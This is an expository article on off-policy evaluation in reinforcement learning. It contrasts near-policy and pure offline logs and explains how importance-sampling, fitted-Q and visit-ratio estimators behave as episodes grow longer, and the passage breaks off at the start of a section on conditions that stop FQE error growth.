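# Near-policy and pure offline datasets for evaluating reinforcement-learning policies from logged data

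## Judging a policy from records of other policies

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning for making sequences of decisions in which each choice affects both the immediate payoff and the situation for the next choice. A policy is a rule for making these choices. Off-policy evaluation (OPE) means estimating how well one policy would perform using only a log of what happened under other policies.

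Suppose a hospital has a program that recommends drug doses, hour by hour, for patients in intensive care, but has never used it to treat anyone. Trying it on a few hundred patients would show how good it is, but few ethics boards would allow that without some earlier evidence. The hospital does have several years of charts from patients whose doctors chose the doses. Off-policy evaluation (OPE) uses those charts to estimate how patients would have fared under the program.

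Trial runs are also a problem outside medicine. A robot cannot safely crash thousands of times while it learns, and a network controller cannot overload a working backbone to find a better routing rule (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Thomas and Brunskill (2016) add the examples of websites that choose advertisements and software that plans a student's curriculum in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. In commerce, the usual aim is to choose among candidate recommender systems before customers see any of them. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) study that case in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* and stress that the estimate's accuracy depends heavily on which policy collected the data.

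### What there is to estimate

At each step $t$, the decision-maker observes a state $s_t$ (the patient's readings), takes an action $a_t$ (a dose) and receives a reward $r_t$, a number that scores the immediate result. The environment then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$. The logged record of one step, $(s_t, a_t, r_t, s_{t+1})$, is called a transition. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action $a$ in each state $s$. An episode is one complete run from a starting state, and the horizon $T$ is the number of steps in it. Real episodes vary in length, so analysts can pad the short ones with dummy steps that carry no reward, as *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) describes.

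The value of a policy is the total reward it collects in an episode, on average:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward that arrives 100 steps into the episode counts for about 37 per cent of its value. The expectation averages over all the randomness in the starting state, the policy's choices and the environment's responses.

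If we were allowed to run the target policy $\pi$, the policy being evaluated, we could easily estimate $V(\pi)$ by running it for many episodes and averaging their returns, where an episode's return is the sum of its discounted rewards. In OPE, however, $\pi$ has usually produced none of the data. The log comes from a behaviour policy $\pi_b$, which may be a mixture of several policies.

Most methods also assume that the recorded state contains everything relevant to the choice of the logged action and to what happens next. This assumption can fail when people made the decisions. A doctor may raise the dose because a patient looks grey, but if the chart doesn't record the patient's appearance, it shows only a high dose followed by a bad outcome. Voloshin and colleagues list settings with such unrecorded variables among those that off-policy evaluation research had neglected.

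### Two kinds of log

A near-policy dataset is a log from a policy close to the target. For example, an app might use a trained policy, with some random choices mixed in, to decide whether to send its users a notification. If its engineers want to know how the policy would do with fewer random choices, they have a log from almost the same policy. A pure offline dataset is a log produced without reference to the target. The hospital charts are an example. They record the decisions of many doctors, good and bad, over years in which practice changed, and none of those doctors was trying to act like the program. The two names come from *On Instrumental Variable Regression for Deep Offline Policy Evaluation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2021), which calls near-policy data easy and pure offline data hard. The word "offline" can mislead, because an analyst with a near-policy dataset also works from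 a fixed log and never touches the live system.

The same product can need both pure offline and near-policy data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a notification policy whose first version learned entirely from the logs of the system it was meant to replace. The platform used estimates computed from the old policy's logs to choose which new policies to test live. It released a policy that passed to a fraction of users, with some random exploration, and retrained it every day on the data it generated. Over several weeks, the logged data shifted from pure offline towards near-policy.

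Logs can fall anywhere between near-policy and pure offline, and an experimenter can control where with a single setting. Voloshin and colleagues follow a trained policy with probability $1 - \varepsilon$ and pick an action uniformly at random with probability $\varepsilon$. If the target has $\varepsilon = 0$, a log made at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is close to it, while a log made at $\varepsilon = 1$ contains only random actions. Historical logs are more mixed. The log of a full training run, for instance, includes clumsy early behaviour and later behaviour that may resemble the target. The label "pure offline" therefore describes where a log came from, and only roughly indicates how far it is from a particular target.

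### Mismatch, shift and coverage

Policy mismatch is the difference in how likely the target policy $\pi$ and the logging policy $\pi_b$ are to choose an action in a given state. The ratio $\eta(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)/\pi_b(a \mid s)$ measures it, and if this ratio is 1 everywhere, the policies are identical. Distribution shift also reflects where those actions lead. It is the difference between the states and actions in the log and those the target policy would encounter. For states alone, it is measured by $w(s)$, the share of its time that the target policy would spend in state $s$ divided by the share of the log spent there. *A Review of Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Uehara, Shi and Kallus, 2022) uses separate symbols for these two ratios. Their product, $w(s)\,\eta(s,a)$, is the corresponding ratio for state-action pairs.

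Two policies can have a lot of mismatch with no shift in states. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give an example with two actions and a single state that always leads back to itself. The behaviour policy takes each action with probability 1/2, and the target policy always takes the same one. The ratio for the target's action is 2 at every step, but both policies spend all their time in the same state, so $w = 1$.

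Suppose a delivery robot turns left or right at the entrance of a building. The behaviour policy turns right in 5 per cent of episodes and the target policy in 95 per cent, but they act identically after that. Because of this one decision, the target policy would visit the rooms on the right 19 times as often as the behaviour policy did.

Coverage is the extent to which the log contains the states and actions that the target would visit. A log can have good coverage without resembling the target. If a hundred different policies produced it, the typical episode may look nothing like the target's, while every situation the target would meet still turns up often enough to learn from. Jiang and Xie use a worst-case measure:

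$$C_\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)}$$

Here $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the share of time the target policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted, and $d^D(s,a)$ is the share of the data with that state and action. Without discounting, $C_\pi$ is 2 in the coin-toss example and 19 for the robot. If the target policy takes an action in some state where the behaviour policy never takes it, $C_\pi$ is infinite.

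Many methods rest on a support condition, which requires $\pi_b(a \mid s) > 0$ wherever $\pi(a \mid s) > 0$. Thomas and Brunskill point out that this typically excludes deterministic behaviour policies. For example, if a hospital ward always follows one dosing protocol, its records would not show what a different dose would have done. Voloshin and colleagues add that in practice analysts often cannot verify the condition.

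To evaluate a target policy, the log has to cover only that policy's path. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with finding the best policy, which requires coverage of the best policy's path. A log can therefore cover too little to improve a policy safely but enough to evaluate one.

Researchers have not settled on a single definition of coverage. The maximum ratio is often too strict, since an analyst who describes states by a few features, such as age and blood pressure, can learn about one patient from others who share them. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and Huang, 2026) studies the case where the analyst assumes only that the target's value is a weighted sum of such features. The paper found that the right definition of coverage for this case was still unclear, and proposed a new one based on how the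 features change from step to step.

### Ways of computing the estimate

The oldest approach keeps the logged returns and changes how much each one counts. Importance sampling (IS) multiplies the action ratios along an episode:

$$\rho_{0:t} = \prod_{k=0}^{t} \frac{\pi(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_b(a_k \mid s_k)}$$

This number is how many times likelier the target was than the behaviour policy to make the logged choices up to step $t$. Ordinary IS weights each of the $n$ episodes by its full product and averages:

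$$\hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho^{i}_{0:T-1} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r^i_t$$

Given the support condition and the correct probabilities, the estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many logs, but the estimate from any single log can be implausible. Suppose two episodes have returns of 10 and 4 and weights of 3 and 0.5. Ordinary IS gives $(30 + 2)/2 = 16$, which is higher than either return. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$, and gives $32/3.5$, or about 9.1. A weighted estimate always lies within the range of the observed returns, but it has some bias, which shrinks toward zero as episodes accumulate.

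Per-decision importance sampling rests on the fact that a reward cannot depend on actions taken after it. Each reward therefore gets only the ratios up to its own step:

$$\hat V_{\text{PDIS}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left( \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r^i_t\, \rho^{i}_{0:t} \right)$$

Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two ideas by normalising the weights separately at each step, and call the result the most practical estimator in the family. All these versions need whole episodes and the behaviour policy's probability of taking each logged action. Many systems do not record that probability. Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, mention, for example, behaviour policies that mix machine learning with hard-coded business rules. When the probabilities are missing, the analyst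 has to estimate them from the log, which can add error.

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) does without those probabilities. It estimates the function $Q(s,a)$, the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the target policy from then on. The procedure starts from a guess, usually $Q_0 = 0$, and repeats one regression:

$$Q_k = \arg\min_{Q} \sum_{(s,a,r,s')} \Big( Q(s,a) - \big[\, r + \gamma\, Q_{k-1}(s',a') \,\big] \Big)^2, \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')$$

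For every logged transition, the analyst takes the recorded reward and next state $s'$, draws the next action $a'$ from the target policy, and looks up the previous round's estimate for that state and action. The sum in square brackets is the number to predict from $s$ and $a$. If $Q_0$ is zero, the first round predicts only the immediate reward, the second predicts two steps of reward, and each later round adds one more step. After the last round, the analyst estimates $V(\pi)$ by averaging $Q$ over starting states and the target policy's actions in them.

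The target policy enters FQE only through $a'$, the next action it would take. The analyst can compute that action exactly from the policy, but must estimate the environment's response from the data. The logged transitions may come from any mixture of policies, but they need to include pairs like $(s', a')$, because the regression extrapolates where such pairs are missing.

The analyst can also use the same transitions to learn a model of the environment, estimating how likely each next state is, what reward follows and when episodes end. The analyst then runs the target policy in this model and averages the returns. Jiang and Li warn that, as with regression on values, the estimate is biased if the chosen family of functions cannot represent the truth, and the analyst generally cannot determine the size of the bias from the data.

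Doubly robust estimators start from a fitted $\hat Q$, from FQE or a learned model, and use importance weights to correct it. With $\hat V(s)$ for the average of $\hat Q(s,a)$ over the target's actions, the basic form is

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ \hat V(s^i_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \rho^i_{0:t} \big( r^i_t + \gamma \hat V(s^i_{t+1}) - \hat Q(s^i_t,a^i_t) \big) \right]$$

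The term in round brackets is the amount by which one logged step turned out better or worse than $\hat Q$ predicted. If $\hat Q$ is accurate, these differences are small, so large weights can distort the estimate only a little. If $\hat Q$ is zero everywhere, the formula reduces to per-decision IS. The estimator is called doubly robust because, as the number of episodes grows, it converges on the true value if either the weights or $\hat Q$ is right. It needs everything that IS needs, plus enough data to fit $\hat Q$. Jiang and Li add that $\hat Q$ should be fitted on separate data to keep the estimate unbiased, so a small log may have to be split in two.

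Thomas and Brunskill developed a version with normalised weights, which can give misleading estimates on very small logs. With a single episode, every normalised weight equals 1, so the expected result is the value of the behaviour policy, not the target policy. As more episodes from one behaviour policy accumulate, the expected result moves towards the target policy's value.

### Scoring an estimate and counting the data

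The simplest score is absolute error, $|\hat V(\pi) - V(\pi)|$. Mean squared error averages the squared difference over repeated logs. It equals the estimator's variance plus the square of its bias, so a slightly biased method such as weighted IS can have a lower mean squared error than an unbiased one. Squaring also lets a few large errors dominate the average, which is why Fu and colleagues preferred absolute error.

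In practice, the task is often to pick one policy out of several, so the size of the error in each estimate may not matter. Rank correlation compares the order of the estimates with the order of the true values, and ranges from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for a complete reversal. Regret@k is the difference in true value between the best policy in the whole set and the best of the $k$ policies with the highest estimates.

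These scores can disagree badly. Suppose three policies have true values of 50, 51 and 52. Estimates of 80, 81 and 82 are each off by 30, but they rank the policies correctly, so the rank correlation is 1 and the regret is zero. If the estimates are instead 51.5, 51 and 50.5, none is off by more than 1.5, but the order is reversed, and choosing the policy with the highest estimate means deploying the worst one.

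Each score requires the target policy's true value. Researchers get this value by running the policy in a simulator, for at least 1,000 episodes per policy in the benchmark by Fu and colleagues and 10,000 in the study by Voloshin and colleagues. A hospital deciding about its dosing program has no true value to compare with its estimate.

Describing the size of a log also takes two figures, the number of episodes and the number of transitions. Two of the pure offline training sets in Chen and colleagues' work rank in opposite order on these figures. The set for Catch, a small game in which every episode lasts 9 steps, has 1,800 episodes and 16,200 transitions. The set for Cartpole Swingup, a simulated balancing task with 1,000 steps per episode, has 270 episodes and 270,000 transitions. Which set is effectively larger depends on the evaluation method. Trajectory-wise importance sampling gets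 one weighted return from each episode, so Catch gives it more than six times as much data. FQE treats each transition as a training example, so Cartpole Swingup gives it more than sixteen times as much.

Neither figure is enough by itself. Transitions from the same episode depend on one another, so 1,000 of them carry less information than 1,000 independent ones. Jiang and Xie note that theorists commonly assume independence anyway to keep the analysis simple. $V(\pi)$ is also an average over starting states, and a log with few episodes contains few of them.

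*Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that most methods' guarantees assume many episodes, which is often unrealistic where data are expensive. Mobile health studies, for example, have few patients but a very large number of decision points for each. Uehara and colleagues explain that step-by-step reweighting does not converge on the right answer in such a study, however long the researchers follow each patient. Other estimators can converge even on a single patient's record if the way patients respond stays the same over time and the distribution of starting states is known.

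## Theory of reweighting: how policy mismatch compounds with episode length

In importance sampling, the weight of an episode is a product with one factor for each step. Small differences between the target and behaviour policies therefore compound, and a log whose behaviour policy is close enough to the target for ten-step episodes can be useless for episodes of a thousand steps.

### The variance of an episode's weight

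In any state $s$, the action ratio $\pi(a \mid s)/\pi_b(a \mid s)$ averages 1 over the behaviour policy's choices. Its average square, or second moment, is

$$m(s) = \sum_a \pi_b(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_b(a \mid s)}\right)^2 = \sum_a \frac{\pi(a \mid s)^2}{\pi_b(a \mid s)}$$

This equals 1 if the two policies choose identically in $s$, and is larger otherwise. Suppose it has the same value $m$ in every state. Then, whatever happened earlier in the episode, each further step multiplies the expected squared weight by $m$. The weight itself always averages 1, so over $T$ steps

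$$\mathbb{E}\left[\rho_{0:T-1}^2\right] = m^T, \qquad \mathrm{Var}\left(\rho_{0:T-1}\right) = m^T - 1$$

If $m(s)$ varies between states, the second moment lies somewhere between the $T$-th powers of its smallest and largest values.

The effective sample size is the number of episodes from the target policy that would give about the same precision as the weighted log. For a large log of $n$ episodes, the mean squared error of weighted importance sampling is close to $\frac{1}{n}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[\rho^2 (G - V)^2]$, where $G$ is an episode's return. One factor of $\rho$ converts an average over the behaviour policy's episodes into an average over the target's, so the expectation equals $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\rho\,(G-V)^2]$. If $\rho$ is unrelated to how far the return falls from its mean $V$, this is $m^T\,\mathrm{Var}_\pi(G)$. Averaging $n$ episodes from the target would give an error of $\mathrm{Var}_\pi(G)/n$,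 so the effective sample size is about $n/m^T$.

That last step is a rule of thumb, since weights and returns are often correlated, but the exponential growth of the weights' variance doesn't depend on it. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) named the problem in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* and worked out an exact case in which the states form a ring. At each step the behaviour policy moves clockwise with some fixed probability, and the target policy moves anticlockwise with the same probability. If the probability is 0.6, their formula gives $m = 7/6$, and the weights' variance is about 5 million after 100 steps.

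### How near is near?

Chen and colleagues' experiment supplies exploration rates for a worked example. The figures below are a fresh calculation from those settings and do not appear in their paper. There are three actions. The target policy picks uniformly at random with probability 0.1 and otherwise takes its favourite, so its action probabilities are 0.933, 0.033 and 0.033. The behaviour policy has the same favourite but explores with probability 0.3, which gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Then

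$$m = \frac{0.933^2}{0.8} + 2 \times \frac{0.033^2}{0.1} = \frac{10}{9}$$

If the behaviour policy instead chooses uniformly at random, $m$ is 2.62. The table shows the factor $m^T$ by which the effective sample size shrinks.

| Steps in an episode | Behaviour explores with probability 0.3 | Behaviour is uniformly random |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.6 | 5,800 |
| 152 | 9 million | about $10^{64}$ |
| 1,000 | about $10^{46}$ | about $10^{418}$ |

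When episodes have 9 steps, 1,800 reweighted near-policy episodes are about as informative as 700 episodes from the target policy, which is a tolerable loss. The same number of episodes from a random policy is less informative than a single target episode. At 152 steps, the near-policy log is useless too, even though neither policy has changed.

Over 152 steps, the target policy takes one of its two less-favoured actions about 10 times, while the behaviour policy does so about 30 times. The behaviour policy takes them 10 times or fewer in only about one episode in 300,000. A log of a few thousand episodes will therefore almost certainly contain no episode that looks like a typical one from the target policy, even though the two policies would pick the same action most of the time.

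Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) prove in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that, under standard mixing conditions, the weight of a logged episode shrinks towards zero as the episode gets longer. In the example, a typical weight after 152 steps is about $4 \times 10^{-7}$. The average is still 1, because a tiny share of episodes have enormous weights. If rewards are positive, ordinary importance sampling therefore gives an estimate near zero from almost every log one could realistically collect, and it is unbiased only because very rare logs give very large estimates.

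An analyst can compute an effective sample size from the logged weights as $(\sum_i \rho_i)^2 / \sum_i \rho_i^2$. A low value is a warning that a few large weights dominate the estimate, but a high value is weaker evidence that the estimate is reliable, because the log may be missing rare episodes with huge weights. The formula also never gives a value below 1, however large the true loss of effective sample size is.

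The example also understates how severe the mismatch can be in a pure offline dataset, because a random policy at least tries every action. If the behaviour policy explores as little as the target, with probability 0.1, but has a different favourite action in some state, then $m$ in that state is about 26, ten times its value under random choice. Two such disagreements in an episode cut the effective sample size by a factor of nearly 700, even if the policies are identical everywhere else. Logs of competent people or of finished products may well be like this, because both have firm habits of their own.

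Whether a dataset counts as "near" the target policy therefore depends on the horizon. To keep the loss below a factor of about 2.7 over $T$ steps, $m$ can exceed 1 by only about $1/T$. For 1,000 steps, the behaviour policy in the example would have to explore with a probability of about 0.11 instead of 0.3. This calculation applies only to estimators that multiply ratios along the episode.

### Per-decision and normalised weights

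Because per-decision importance sampling leaves out the ratios that come after each reward, the weight on the tenth reward in the example has a second moment of only 2.9, but the weight on the thousandth has one of about $10^{46}$. The method therefore helps most when the important rewards come early. In a game with a reward only at the end, it is identical to ordinary importance sampling.

Discounting can help because it shrinks the late rewards while their weights grow. The reward at step $t$ contributes a term of order $\gamma^{2t} m^{t+1}$ to the variance, and these terms stop growing with $t$ if $\gamma^2 m \le 1$. In the example, that requires a discount factor below about 0.95. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the terms still grow by about 9 per cent per step. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill derive bounds with the same two regimes. The variance grows no faster than $T^2$ if discounting or fading rewards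 offset the growth of the weights, but exponentially if $\gamma$ is close enough to 1 and the rewards do not fade.

In short episodes, dropping factors from the product can increase the variance. Suppose every episode gives a reward of +1 and then −1. Every return is zero, so ordinary importance sampling gives an estimate of exactly zero each time. Per-decision weighting multiplies the two rewards by different weights, so they no longer cancel and the estimate becomes noisy. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill built two-step problems where the same thing happens even though the rewards don't cancel. In one of them, the variance is 0.23 for ordinary importance sampling and 0.27 for the per-decision version. The increase comes from the covariance between weighted rewards at different steps, which can rise even if each weighted reward becomes less variable.

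Normalising the weights keeps the estimate within the range of the logged returns, but it doesn't add information about the target policy. When one episode's weight is much larger than the others, the estimate is roughly that episode's return. In the ring example, Liu, Tang and colleagues show that the error of the normalised estimate on a large log still contains a factor that grows as $m^T$.

### A limit for unbiased estimators

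Perhaps a cleverer formula could avoid the problem. Jiang and Li show that, without further assumptions, no unbiased one can. They take the state to be the entire history of the episode, so that two different histories never lead to the same state. They also assume discrete observations and actions, no discounting, and a reward only at the end. For $n$ episodes, any unbiased estimator then satisfies

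$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat V) \ge \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=0}^{T} \mathbb{E}\left[\rho_{0:t-1}^2 \, \mathrm{Var}\big(V(s_t) \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}\big)\right]$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the target policy's expected reward from that point on, $s_T$ is the final outcome, and the weight before the first step is 1. The inner variance measures how much the environment's random response to an action changes the expected reward. At each step, this variance is multiplied by the squared weight of the episode so far.

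The doubly robust estimator reaches this bound exactly if its $\hat Q$ is perfect. A better $\hat Q$ can therefore remove the noise caused by the behaviour policy's choice of actions, but not the noise caused by the environment. In a fully deterministic environment, the bound contains only the variation between starting states, and the weights drop out.

Suppose luck contributes equally at every step and $m = 10/9$ as before. With 9 steps, the smallest possible variance is about 1.7 times what the same number of episodes from the target policy would give. With 152 steps it is about 590,000 times as large, which is lower than the factor of 9 million for plain weighting but still too large to be useful.

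The bound covers only unbiased estimators, so a biased one might still have a smaller error on a particular log. *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) extends the result to continuous states and actions and to a much wider class of estimators, for large logs. If an estimator has to work when the whole history matters, its best achievable error still generally grows exponentially with the horizon. The exceptions are cases where the two policies become increasingly alike over the episode, or where outcomes stop being random. The paper's bound is the same whether or not the analyst knows the behaviour policy's probabilities.

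### Ratios of visits instead of products of actions

The way out is to assume more about the environment. Suppose the recorded state really does contain everything that affects what happens next. Then it doesn't matter how an episode reached a state, and the analyst can pool all the episodes that passed through it. For a reward at step $t$, the relevant weight is no longer the product of ratios along one particular route. It is the average of that product over every logged route to the same state and action, and this average equals a ratio of visits:

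$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[\rho_{0:t} \mid s_t, a_t\right] = w_t(s_t)\,\eta(s_t,a_t), \qquad w_t(s) = \frac{d_t^\pi(s)}{d_t^{\pi_b}(s)}$$

Here $d_t^\pi(s)$ is the probability that the target policy is in state $s$ at step $t$, and $\eta$ is the single-step action ratio. Estimation with this weight is often called marginalised importance sampling.

In the ring, both policies visit all the states equally often in the long run, so $w = 1$. The weight of a reward is then 1.5 or 0.67, depending on the action, whether the reward comes after ten steps or a million.

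Jiang and Li also derived a lower bound for environments where different histories can lead to the same state, which has the same form as the previous bound but with the visit ratio in place of the product. Kallus and Uehara showed that, in this setting, the best achievable error for rewards between 0 and $R$ is at most about $C' R^2 (T+1)^2/n$, where $C'$ is the largest visit ratio for any state and action. Without pooling histories that reach the same state, the corresponding upper bound contains the largest action ratio raised to the power $T+1$.

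The catch is that nobody knows $w_t$, because it depends on the environment as well as on the two policies. Xie, Ma and Wang (2019), in *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling*, build the ratio up one step at a time. For each state, they reweight the logged transitions by a single action ratio to estimate where the target would go next. They push the estimated distribution of states forward by one step, and divide it by the share of the log in each state. No product of ratios ever appears. Given enough episodes, the mean squared error of a clipped version is at most

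$$\frac{4}{n}\,\tau_a \tau_s \left(T\sigma^2 + T^3 R^2\right)$$

where $\tau_a$ and $\tau_s$ are the largest action and state ratios and $\sigma^2$ bounds the noise in the rewards. If both ratios exceed 1 by no more than an amount of order $1/T$, the bound falls to the level of simply averaging episodes from the target. Even for this estimator, then, what counts as near depends on the horizon, but the penalty for missing the mark is far milder.

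This method needs a log with repeated visits to each state at each step, so it suits problems with few states, though the number of actions can be large. Its error can exceed the lower bound by a factor of up to $T$. *Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2020) followed with an estimator of the same type that attains the bound as the log grows. *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) found that estimating values by regression gives exactly the same result as this kind of reweighting if the analyst keeps a separate entry for every state and action.

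For long or endless processes with many states, Liu, Tang and colleagues use a balance condition instead. In the long run, the target's visits to a state must equal the flow into it from other states. A correct $w$ therefore satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big(w(s)\,\eta(s,a) - w(s')\big) f(s')\right] = 0$$

for every test function $f$, with the average taken over logged transitions. They search for the $w$ whose worst violation, over a large family of test functions, is smallest. If that family includes the target's true value function, the worst violation also limits the error in the final estimate, apart from sampling noise. In their simulated taxi problem, this method became more accurate as episodes got longer while ordinary weighting got worse.

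Kallus and Uehara combine visit ratios with fitted values. Their doubly robust estimator replaces the older version's product $\rho_{0:t}$ with $w_t\,\eta$. The estimate attains the lower bound if both the ratio and $\hat Q$ converge on the truth, even if they converge so slowly that halving the error takes 16 times as much data. They treat processes that never end in a companion paper, *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019).

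### What the visit ratios cannot fix

All this depends on the state being complete. If it isn't, pooling can bias the estimate. The product of action ratios avoids this bias, provided the logging system recorded the true probabilities of its choices. An analyst can make the state complete by defining it as the full history, but then different histories never lead to the same state, so the visit ratio equals the product again and the improvement is lost. Jiang and Li remark that every assumption made in evaluation lowers the credibility of the estimate, but assuming a complete state is often worthwhile because it gives an exponential improvement.

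Coverage is the other limit, because the polynomial bounds contain the largest visit ratio as a constant, and that constant may itself grow exponentially with the horizon. For example, a corridor might have 20 rooms with two doors in each, where the wrong door leads to a dead end. The target policy always picks the right door, and the behaviour policy picks by coin toss. Only about one logged episode in a million reaches the end of the corridor, so the visit ratio there is about a million, the same as the product of the action ratios. The earlier coin-toss example with a single state has the same action ratios, but its state ratio stays at 1. The visit ratio therefore depends not only on the action probabilities but also on whether the environment brings the policies back to the same states after they diverge.

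A single choice can make coverage poor. The delivery robot's log contains few trips to the rooms on the right, so the one decision at the entrance gives the weights a second moment of about 18. Visit ratios don't reduce this, because the two policies never differ after that decision and there are no later factors to average away.

Visit ratios also do not guarantee lower variance over short horizons. In the earlier two-step problem, the variance is 0.32 with the exact visit ratios, compared with 0.23 for ordinary importance sampling and 0.27 for per-decision weights. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill find that over long horizons the variance is at most of order $T^2$, if the ratios are known and stay below a fixed ceiling. This growth is modest, since the value itself can grow in proportion to $T$. Estimating the ratios adds further error.

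### Weaker assumptions in 2026

Estimating a visit ratio in a large state space requires a family of candidate functions, and many of the guarantees hold only if that family meets strong conditions. In balance methods, for instance, the test functions must be rich enough to detect errors in every candidate ratio. Two papers from 2026 relax such requirements in different ways.

van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, assume only that the family of candidate ratios contains the true one, or something close to it. Their method begins with a guess and uses it to reweight the logged transitions. It then moves the reweighted data one step forward under the target policy, mixes in the distribution of starting states, and fits a new ratio to the result. The fit minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one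 probability distribution is from another. With unlimited data and a family that contains the true ratio, every round multiplies the remaining divergence by at most $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, about 69 rounds are enough to halve it.

The method also doesn't need the behaviour policy's action probabilities. It needs only starting states, the target policy's choices, and logged transitions, which can be pooled from many episodes. This makes it a natural candidate for pure offline datasets, where the log often mixes data from policies that nobody recorded.

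Li and Jiang (2026), in *Q-MMR*, argue that learning the true ratio takes strong assumptions and is not necessary anyway. They give every logged data point its own weight, starting from 1, and choose the weights one step at a time so that

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \hat w_t^i\, f(s_t^i, a_t^i) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat w_{t-1}^i\, f(s_t^i, \pi)$$

for every candidate value function $f$, where $f(s,\pi)$ averages $f$ over the target's actions. The only assumption about the candidates is that they include the target's true $Q$. If a patient's prospects depend only on age and blood pressure, for example, then the weights have to balance those two features and can ignore everything else on the chart.

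There are as many weights at each step as there are episodes, which would normally risk overfitting. However, the error bound depends on how well the weights achieve the balance and on their root mean square at each step divided by $\sqrt{n}$, not on how complex the family of candidates is. The second moment of the weights therefore still measures how useful the log is, but it no longer has to grow as $m^T$. If the log covers the target badly, the weights have to be large or the balance fails, and the analyst can see either problem in the data.

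The analyst still has to assume that the chosen family contains the true ratio or the true $Q$, and neither method provides evidence about situations missing from the log. For those situations, van der Laan and Kallus offer a version that counts the target policy's rewards only until it first reaches a state-action pair that a learned classifier labels as not covered by the log. If rewards are never negative, the quantity being estimated is a lower bound on the target's value. With negative rewards this is no longer guaranteed, because the omitted rewards could be negative. The share of the target's discounted time that remains indicates how much of its behaviour the log covers.

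## Theory of fitted values: when more data helps and when it cannot

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) avoids products of action ratios, but its errors can grow from one round to the next. Each round fits a regression to targets that include the previous round's estimates. If those estimates are wrong for the state-action pairs that the target policy would reach next, the regression fits the errors along with the data.

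### How errors pass from one round to the next

Suppose the analyst describes every state-action pair by $d$ numbers, its features $\phi(s,a)$, and the target's true $Q$ is a weighted sum of them, $\phi(s,a)^\top\theta^*$. Theorists call this assumption realizability. Each round of FQE is then a linear regression that produces new weights $\theta_k$. Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021), in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, worked out how far these weights end up from $\theta^*$. The answer depends on one matrix:

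$$L = \hat\Lambda^{-1}\,\frac{\Phi^\top \bar\Phi}{N}, \qquad \hat\Lambda = \frac{\Phi^\top\Phi}{N} + \lambda I$$

The rows of $\Phi$ are the features of the $N$ logged state-action pairs. The rows of $\bar\Phi$ are the features of the states that came next, each paired with the action the target would take there. The small penalty $\lambda$ keeps the regression stable. In words, $L$ takes a set of weights, predicts the value of every next step from them, and regresses those predictions on the current features. A round of FQE does this and also discounts by $\gamma$, so the error follows the rule

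$$\theta_k - \theta^* = \gamma L\,(\theta_{k-1} - \theta^*) + u$$

where $u$ collects the noise in the logged rewards and next states, plus a slight pull from the penalty. Starting from $\theta_0 = 0$, the error after $K$ rounds is

$$\theta_K - \theta^* = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} (\gamma L)^k u \;-\; (\gamma L)^K \theta^*$$

Both terms contain powers of $\gamma L$. If repeated multiplication by $\gamma L$ shrinks every vector, the initial error fades and the accumulated noise stays finite. If it stretches vectors in some direction, the error in that direction grows geometrically, and extra rounds make the estimate worse.

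With a single feature, $L$ is a number. If the feature grows by 10 per cent at every step, $L = 1.1$, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ a hundred rounds multiply the starting error by about 5,000. If the feature stays the same size, $L = 1$, and a hundred rounds cut the error to 37 per cent of its starting value.

Wang and colleagues also simulated the problem with 100 features and $\gamma = 0.99$. They drew the current and next features of each transition independently at random, and set the rewards so that the true weights fitted every transition exactly. The error still grew exponentially over 100 rounds, quickly with 100 transitions and more slowly with 200.

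The log contained enough information to solve for the 100 unknown weights directly, because each transition gives an exact equation for them. A larger log would also have made the iteration converge. The current and next features are unrelated, so $L$ tends to zero as data accumulate, and $\gamma L$ expanded only because the sample was small. If $\gamma L$ still expands with unlimited data, a larger log gives a more accurate estimate of the expansion but does not remove it.

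### Two conditions that stop the growth

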